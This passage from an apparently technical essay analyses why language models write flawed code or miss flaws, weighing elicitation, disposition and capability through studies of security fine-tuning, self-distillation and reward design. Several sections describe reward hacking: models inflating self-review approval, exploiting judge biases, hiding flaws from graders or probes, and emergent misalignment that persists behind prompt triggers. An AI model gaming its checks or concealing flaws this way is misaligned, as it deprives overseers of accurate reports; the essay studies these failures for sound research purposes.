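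The comparison alone doesn't establish this. A model could be good at programming and still lack the specific skill of choosing a useful next step, which standard benchmarks don't measure. Most scores were also so low that the benchmarks had little variation to predict. The size of GPT-5.5's lead also depends on the judge. On a smaller sample scored with partial credit, it led by 25.5 points when GPT-5.4 judged, but by 8.2 and 5.0 points when models from other developers did.

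An intervention by Harfi and colleagues provides better evidence. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the scoring criteria for each end-of-task test and let it answer again. Human raters preferred the new reply in 80 per cent of 144 comparisons, not counting ties, so the model could evidently write replies that people liked better without any change to its weights. However, the criteria were specific to each conversation, so the model may have learned from them which detail to use. It could also tell from them that its reply would be scored, as Harfi and colleagues acknowledge. Raters preferred the new reply 70 per cent of the time even when the original had passed, so part of the preference may be unrelated to the failure. The study also covers only one model.

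The experiment shows an elicitation failure in Gemini. The failure was also one of disposition if a helpful person would have offered the packing list unasked. Many would, but some users who sign off just want the conversation to end.

### The unguarded `malloc` from start to finish

A study of the missing overflow check would start with two sets of requests for C functions. In the first set, the check matters because the program reads the count from a file and runs on a 32-bit device. The second set would show whether the model has merely started adding checks everywhere, since the surrounding code already limits the count to 100. The researchers would run each program with very large counts instead of looking for a particular line, so that they accept any working defence. After each program, they would also ask the model to list the program's weaknesses, to find out whether it can flag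 flaws it doesn't avoid.

They would first take the original request, which mentions neither the device nor the source of the file, word it in several ways, and sample perhaps 64 programs per wording at temperature 1. If a fifth of the programs contain a suitable check, the model can write one. If none do, all three explanations remain possible.

Next, the researchers would add the missing facts about the device and the files, and then name the danger. If the model adds the check when given only the facts, and only where the check matters, that points to elicitation. If it adds the check only after they name the danger, that points to disposition, or to difficulty in noticing the danger unaided. Blain and Noiseux's instruction hardly helped at temperature 0, so it is worth repeating with varied samples. If the researchers dictated the exact comparison, that n must not exceed `SIZE_MAX / sizeof(int)`,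 success would show only that the model can copy the check into the right place.

If the model occasionally writes sound programs, having it filter its own outputs would test whether it can pick them out. Success would show that the ability is usable, but not why sound programs are rare.

The worked examples should come in two versions. The first would show careful programs that check their inputs but never allocate memory. If the model then guards its allocations, the examples have changed its standard of care without teaching it anything about overflow, which is strong evidence of a disposition failure. The second version would include guarded allocations. If only this version works, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may be copying a pattern.

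If the flaw persists, the researchers would fine-tune copies of the model on 1, 5, 20 and 100 correct programs. They would test each copy on allocations that need a different check, such as an image whose size is width times height times bytes per pixel. They would calculate EDL only from the tokens that determine whether the program contains a check, so that learning the examples' indentation doesn't count. They would also train two copies as controls. One would train on programs with the checks placed at random, which should teach it nothing about when to add one. The other would learn to add an equally short but arbitrary line, such as a comment with a fixed phrase, which the model can certainly write.

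If the model had a strong habit but understood overflow, it might initially give the check a probability of only one in a thousand. The loss on the first demonstration would be about 10 bits, but it should fall quickly, and the model should also handle the image correctly. The model should need about as much training to learn the check as to learn the arbitrary comment. These results would favour disposition, provided that the added facts had already failed to elicit the check.

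With a capability failure, the model might reproduce the check for a simple array but get it wrong for the image, or add it equally often where the count is limited to 100. Its loss would fall slowly, with EDL per example rising for a while, and it would begin to guard new kinds of allocation only after training on hundreds or thousands of programs. Even then, the researchers should confirm that the demonstrations were correct and close to the model's own style before concluding that the model lacks the capability. If they used reinforcement learning instead, a lack of progress could just mean that the model never wrote a check for the training to reward.

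Results may vary by request. Of 100 flawed programs, adding the facts might fix 40, a few demonstrations might fix another 35, and only long training might fix the remaining 25. Those shares would be more informative than a single verdict on the model.

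## What each explanation implies for training

A developer who knew which of those 100 flawed programs had which cause could match a remedy to each group. For the 40 that more facts in the prompt would fix, the developer could write better prompts or train the model to consider such facts without being asked. For the 35 that a few demonstrations would fix, training would need to change the model's default behavior, and for the other 25 it would need to teach the model what it can't yet do. In practice, developers usually choose a remedy without this breakdown, and some remedies hide a flaw instead of removing it.

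### Supplying a missing ability

A model that can't avoid a flaw needs outside help, such as new examples, a stronger teacher, tools, or reinforcement learning with a reliable check.

Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, describe GRPO, a common method that samples a group of answers to one problem and scores each by

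(its reward − the group's average reward)/(the group's standard deviation).

If every answer in a group fails, none beats the group's average and the model learns nothing from that problem. With eight answers per group, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will have a success in only 0.8 per cent of groups, compared with 57 per cent for a model that succeeds once in ten. A model that rarely succeeds therefore needs demonstrations before this kind of training.

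The check also has to stay reliable when a model is trained against it. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) lists three requirements for a check: its approvals match the truth, it takes much less work than producing an answer, and a model trained against it can't systematically get false answers approved. The paper argues that only formal checks, such as running a proof checker or executing a program, currently meet all three. In its simulation of best-of-N selection, a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality gave half the benefit of a perfect judge. Training against an imperfect judge is riskier than selecting with one, because the judge's scores can keep rising after true quality has started to fall.

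### Making silence cost more than an admission

If the flaw is a trained default, developers have to change what training rewards. Suppose a sound program loses no points, a flawed program with a warning loses a, and a flawed program without one loses u if the grader finds the flaw. If the grader finds a fraction s of such flaws, a model that is certain its program is flawed does better by warning the user only when

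s × u > a.

If the penalty is a = 0.3 for an admitted flaw and u = 1 for an unflagged flaw that the grader finds, the grader has to find more than 30 per cent of unflagged flaws. Below that, training rewards silence even though its stated penalty is more than three times as high. The penalty for an admitted flaw should still be above zero, or training gives the model no incentive to fix the flaws it can.

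Training also needs a penalty, f, for needless warnings, so that the model doesn't attach one to everything. If the model gives its program a probability q of being flawed, a warning increases the expected reward when q is above f/(f + su − a). With s = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the threshold is about 17 per cent. Like Kalai's penalties for wrong answers, this penalty changes when the model warns, but not how well it can tell flawed programs from sound ones.

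### Training a good prompt into the default

If a poor prompt caused the flaw, developers can improve the prompt or add a reviewer without changing the model's weights. *MACGen* (2026) surveys ways to do this for secure code, including repeated self-criticism, adding security guidelines to the prompt, and having separate agents review the result. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) compares such prompts with fine-tuning. Both helped, but fine-tuning reduced weaknesses more consistently and introduced fewer new ones, though it required more resources.

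Users often don't know what to ask for, so developers may want a model to respond as if it had been given a good prompt. In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) selected 1,327 Python tasks in which a security flaw was possible. They prompted a strong model, DeepSeek R1, to solve each task by listing the relevant types of weakness, drafting a program and revising it against the list. They then fine-tuned other models on R1's reasoning and programs, leaving out the security prompt. The table shows percentages for one of these models, QwQ 32B. LiveCodeBench tests ordinary programming.

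| Training and request | Secure and working, CWEval | Correct, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, plain request | 48.2 | 59.4 |
| Untrained, simple security reminder | 54.1 | 57.6 |
| Untrained, structured security prompt | 60.7 | 59.4 |
| Trained on R1's solutions, plain request | 62.2 | 52.6 |
| Trained on its own solutions, plain request | 56.8 | 55.8 |

The structured prompt alone achieved nearly the whole improvement, so QwQ already had the ability to avoid most of the failures that training fixed. Training QwQ on its own solutions to the prompted tasks achieved more than half of the improvement without a stronger model. Qwen 32B-D, a weaker model, gained 7.2 points from training on R1's solutions but only 0.7 from training on its own. The structured prompt had raised its score by only 1.2 points, so there was little improvement for training to make the default.

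The models seem to have learned a habit of analysis more than facts about particular flaws. Training on tasks that the filter had classed as unrelated to security gave QwQ 7.6 points, about half of the full gain. Training only on injection flaws, in which a program treats an attacker's text as commands, also improved its security on memory-safety tasks, which include integer overflow. The published figures for the size of that improvement are inconsistent. The habit also lowered QwQ's score on ordinary programming by 6.8 points.

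QwQ wrote the most secure code when the prompt named the exact flaw to avoid, but solutions written with that help were much worse as training examples. According to Wang and colleagues, naming the flaw let the model skip working out what could go wrong, so the solutions didn't demonstrate that step.

### What security fine-tuning leaves unchanged

Other security training has had mixed results. Patir and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-14B with two versions given extra security training. SafeCoder was fine-tuned on secure and insecure examples, and PurpCodeRL was trained with reinforcement learning. On the researchers' quiz about security rules, SafeCoder's scores stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, while PurpCodeRL's were slightly lower on general web-security rules.

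| Model | Working, CWEval | Secure and working, CWEval | Secure and working, BaxBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.9% | 41.2% | 3.8% |
| SafeCoder | 65.5% | 40.3% | 8.4% |
| PurpCodeRL | 51.3% | 30.3% | 4.6% |

SafeCoder solved one fewer task than the original model on CWEval but 18 more on BaxBench. PurpCodeRL did worse than the original on CWEval, mainly because fewer of its programs worked. Of its working programs, 59.0 per cent were secure, compared with 59.8 per cent for the original. Patir and colleagues write that PurpCodeRL did worse than the original on both benchmarks, but in their table it scored slightly higher on BaxBench. Each model had only one attempt per task, so small differences mean little.

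The steady quiz scores suggest that this kind of training changes how a model uses its knowledge, for better or worse, but adds little to that knowledge. That may be enough if the model already knows the rules. But *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) warns that training all of a model's weights on a narrow set of examples can make it forget other skills, and that developers have to repeat the training for each new model family.

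### Self-distillation on flawed questions

Self-distillation trains a model on its own outputs from a better prompt or mode, so that they become its default. Training QwQ on its own security solutions is one example. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* applies the idea to the FaultyScience questions, where models missed most flaws when asked for an answer but said yes when asked whether there was an issue. The method has five steps:

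1. Take 14,408 training questions, each of which at least one annotator had judged impossible to answer as written.
2. Give each question to Qwen2.5-72B twice, once asking for an answer and once asking whether an issue prevents a valid answer, and why.
3. Put a marker at the start of each reply, meaning either "answer" or "diagnose".
4. Fine-tune the same model to produce both replies from the question alone. The loss on the marker counts as much as the average loss over the rest of the reply, so a long answer can't swamp the choice of mode. Diagnoses get a weight of 1 and answers 0.6.
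5. In use, give the model an ordinary question. It writes a marker, then continues in that mode.

After training, the model objected to 67.8 per cent of the flawed test questions when given a plain request, up from 10.8 per cent. Its scores barely changed on a causal-judgment test (42.8 to 41.7 per cent) and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions (34.2 to 33.9 per cent). Training on GPT-4's replies instead raised the objection rate only to 42.7 per cent. GPT-4 had also been worse than Qwen at finding issues when asked directly.

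This result is good evidence against pure inability. Qwen diagnosed every training question itself, without being told what was wrong, and then objected to new questions. If a stronger teacher had written the diagnoses, Qwen might have learned new facts from them. Like other fine-tuning results, this one doesn't distinguish a bad default from a poor request.

The evidence is not conclusive, because 14,408 questions is a lot of training, and Ahn and colleagues didn't measure how much it taught, for instance by excess description length. The choice of questions also gave the model a hint, as every one of them was probably flawed. Moreover, each question appeared with both markers, so the training never showed when to choose which. If p is the probability of the "diagnose" marker, the weighted loss on the markers is

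−log p − 0.6 log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 1/1.6, or 62.5 per cent, for every training question. A model could reach that minimum by diagnosing at random.

The version trained on GPT-4's replies, the only one with a breakdown, seems to have told flawed questions from sound ones better than chance. It chose "diagnose" for 54 per cent of the flawed questions, 32 per cent of the causal-judgment questions and 20 per cent of the GPQA questions. When it chose "diagnose" for a sound question, it usually went on to answer anyway. The self-distilled version's steady benchmark scores are indirect evidence that it rarely refused sound questions, since refusing a fifth of them should have cut its scores by about a fifth. A better test would mix flawed questions with corrected copies, because the questions in the two benchmarks look different from those in FaultyScience.

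Some flaws remained after the training. One question asked how many electrons an atom has when its first two shells are full, with 2, 4 and 6 as the options. A model trained by this method chose 6. The right answer is 10, although the paper gives it as 8.

### When self-distillation makes a model worse

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that a similar method can seriously damage a model's performance in mathematics. In the version they studied, the teacher and student are the same model, but only the teacher has the correct solution in its prompt. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities.

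One 7-billion-parameter model answered 100 problems both with and without the full solution in view. Unaided, it got 30 per cent right and used an average of 13,054 tokens, including about 180 expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "maybe". With the solution, it got 98 per cent right in 1,873 tokens, with about nine such expressions. Separate copies of the model were then fine-tuned on 800 correct answers, written either unaided or with the solution in view. The table shows the percentage of competition problems that each copy solved.

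| Training | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Its own unaided answers | 51.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Its own answers with the solution in view | 20.2 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

Both sets contained only correct answers by the same model, so errors in the answers can't explain the fall. In a separate experiment, the student practised on its own attempts while learning to match the teacher, and its performance dropped by about 40 per cent on AIME 2024 and 15 per cent on AMC 2023. To test the cause, Kim and colleagues ran ordinary reinforcement learning but penalized ten words that express doubt. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than before. The ten words included "check" and "alternatively", so the penalty may have discouraged checking as well as expressing doubt.

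The two studies are compatible because their teachers were given different information. Ahn's teacher had only the question and a request to check it, so the student could learn to do the same. Kim's teacher had the answer, and the student learned to write as confidently as if it had the answer too. Training on solutions that named the security flaw failed for a similar reason. A teacher's prompt can include a request for more care, but it shouldn't contain facts that the student won't have when it is deployed.

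The variety of problems matters too. Self-distillation with the solution in view worked well in earlier chemistry research, where the training and test questions came from the same six types. It did worse on new kinds of test problems. Ahn and colleagues' two general benchmarks might not reveal such a loss.

Training a model to stop expressing doubt could improve its performance on familiar tasks but make it less likely to indicate when its answers are uncertain. This is especially important for flaws the model can't avoid, because users may need that warning.

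Later methods try to keep the doubt. *Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has the model write a prompt that encourages careless reasoning, then trains it away from the reasoning that prompt produces. The method penalizes a token only if the careless prompt made it more probable, which spares most ordinary words. Without using any correct answers in training, it raised average scores across seven mathematics benchmarks by 2.3, 7.5 and 6.0 points for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues keep a teacher with extra information but show it only a short idea for fixing the mistake. They also leave everything before the first error alone. The older method had pushed the model to change the sound reasoning before the error more than the sentence containing it. They report better results and more stable training.

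### When a model can learn from its own judgment

Self-distillation can also use a model's verdicts to decide which of its answers to train on. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, studied when this works. (The lead author is not the Song of the introspection study.) They define the generation-verification gap as how much filtering raises the answers' average quality. With a yes-or-no filter, it equals the verifier gain that Lu and colleagues later measured. If the gap is zero, the model can't learn anything from its own judgment by training on the filtered answers.

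They sampled 128 answers per question from models that had only been pre-trained. Small models had no useful gap in mathematics, even though they solved some of the problems. In larger models, the gap as a share of the possible improvement rose steadily with pre-training computation, at least with the better ways of asking for a verdict. Filtering did not always help, even when answers were easy to check. On 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, it raised Qwen2-72B's accuracy from 8.8 to 25.8 per cent, but the 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing.

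On trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point for every model. Filtering can't help when the right answer is missing from the samples, as it often was in Gekhman's study of facts. This may be why the gap was so small even though GPT 5.4 was much better at checking basketball scores than at recalling them.

Repeating the process soon stops helping. In school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Reviewer A from the earlier example shows one reason. Of the answers it passed, 73 per cent were right. If the model learns to reproduce that mixture and the reviewer's verdicts don't change, the reviewer will accept all the remaining wrong answers, so a second round of filtering will change nothing.

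The answers also became less varied. After several rounds, the model was more likely to be right on a single attempt but less likely to find the right answer at least once in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest this happens because the model can't verify rare correct answers and so settles on wrong ones. Part of the apparent improvement in the first round came from learning the required answer format, an effect they separated from the gap.

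Newer work mostly supports the view that the limit is the model's ability to judge. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model taught itself to solve logic puzzles about two or three people who either always lie or always tell the truth. It couldn't progress to puzzles with six to eight people without being given correct answers. An even smaller model often made correct solutions wrong when it revised them. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models treated their own most common answer as correct, and their performance improved at first but then collapsed.

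Training a model to judge answers can also help it produce them. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that switched to checking its own attempts whenever its progress stalled, which sped up training and improved its answers. The developers focused on hard cases and tied the effect of each verdict to the quality of the attempt, to discourage shortcuts.

### Rewarding a model for passing its own review

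A model that recognizes its flaws appears to offer an easy training signal, since it can review each output and be rewarded when it finds nothing wrong. However, it can also earn this reward by missing more of its flaws.

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a model on instructions with several requirements, such as a length limit and a word to avoid. They turned each request into a checklist and rewarded the model for the share of items that a judge marked as satisfied. With a separate judge, scores on IFEval, a program-graded test of instruction-following, rose by up to 11.1 points. When the model judged itself, its reward rose but its IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent in 400 training steps. They attribute this to the judge approving almost everything. To prevent the collapse, they needed labelled examples of correct verdicts and a penalty for inflated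 approval.

In signal detection terms, the model's threshold for flagging a flaw had risen, and its hit rate would have fallen towards zero. The recognition-production gap would also close, because the model would no longer recognize the flaws it produced, so a developer who tracked only that gap would count the change as a success.

A separate judge removes this route but leaves others open. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), models picked the better of their own stories more often than chance. But when researchers trained a model against a fixed list of criteria and a fixed judge, its stories weren't consistently better than the original model's. The model had shifted from writing better to exploiting the judge's biases.

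The danger applies to any training that rewards signs that an output is sound. A model can get a higher score by removing the flaw, by changing its output so that the reviewer misses the flaw, or, if it shares weights with the reviewer, by changing the reviewer. Training favours whichever change is easiest to reach, even if the model has no intention to deceive.

A probe has the same weakness, because it reads the model's activations, which training changes. If developers penalize a model whenever a probe detects a known flaw, the model may stop producing the flaw. It may also keep producing the flaw but represent it in a form the probe can't read, or stop representing it at all. A new probe trained afterwards could catch the flaw only if the model still represents it. It is safer to use recognition to find flaws and test remedies, and to reward the model on evidence it can't change, such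 as whether a program survives an attack.

Ahn and colleagues largely avoided the problem by recording the model's verdicts once, before training. The model then learned to reproduce those verdicts and couldn't improve its score by changing them.

### Remedies that leave the behaviour in place

A flaw can also stop showing up in tests while remaining in the model. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three common remedies for a known effect in which models fine-tuned on insecure code also begin to behave badly elsewhere, for example by giving dangerous medical advice.

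The first was to dilute the bad examples with good ones. When 20 per cent of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful replies, GPT-4o gave almost no bad answers to standard test questions. But when the system prompt asked it to fill in its answer as a Python string, 22.3 per cent of its answers to the same questions were bad. The request was harmless, but it resembled the code in the training data.

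Another remedy was further training on good examples. After 10,000 of these, models could still pass the standard tests but misbehave when the prompt looked like code. The last remedy, inoculation prompting, adds a statement to the training prompts that the bad behaviour is acceptable there, so that the model doesn't adopt it in general. After training, that statement triggered the bad behaviour, and so did similar statements, even some with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the training examples came from the model itself or included its reasoning.

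Dubiński and colleagues deliberately trained these models on bad examples, on a small scale, so their rates of bad behaviour don't carry over to commercial models. They found that the remedies reduced bad behaviour even when a trigger was present. The practical lesson is to test a remedy for a recognized flaw in settings like those where the model learned the flaw. A model trained to check the result of `malloc` in short, self-contained requests might still leave out the check when it extends an old project that has none.

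### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Training does the most harm when developers mistake an inability for a bad habit and penalize it. Suppose a model can write a sound program only 2 per cent of the time, and training gives 1 point for a program that passes the grader and −1 for one that doesn't. If the grader misses 10 per cent of flawed programs, the average score is about −0.76. If the model learns to hide its flaws so that the grader misses half of them, the average rises to 0.02, even though the model writes no more sound programs than before. Giving 0 points for "I can't do this safely" would make admitting the inability score better than −0.76, but still worse than successful concealment. The developer therefore also has to improve the grader or supply the missing ability.

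Treating an inability as a prompting problem mostly wastes time and computation. Asking a model to take more care can also break output that worked, as happened when GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini criticized its own programs.

The opposite mistake is to train a model on knowledge it already has. The main models in Patir's study already had knowledge of most of the security rules, so more training on those rules could add little and might not change when the models apply them. Such training can also do harm, as it did when Kim's model was trained on answers written with access to the solutions.

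If developers mistake a bad default for a poor request, they leave users to fix it. Only users who know enough to ask for secure code will get it, and the others probably need it more. The extra instruction can also make a model worse at ordinary programming. In Wang's tests, a security reminder lowered the ordinary programming score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 73.1 to 69.0 per cent.

When developers mistake a poor request for a bad default, they train the model too broadly. A model penalized for every missing overflow check may add one even where the surrounding code limits the count to 100. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, one sentence giving the specification priority over the tests stopped the cheating. Penalizing models for satisfying tests that contradict the specification might instead have taught them to ignore tests even when the user wanted the tests to take priority.
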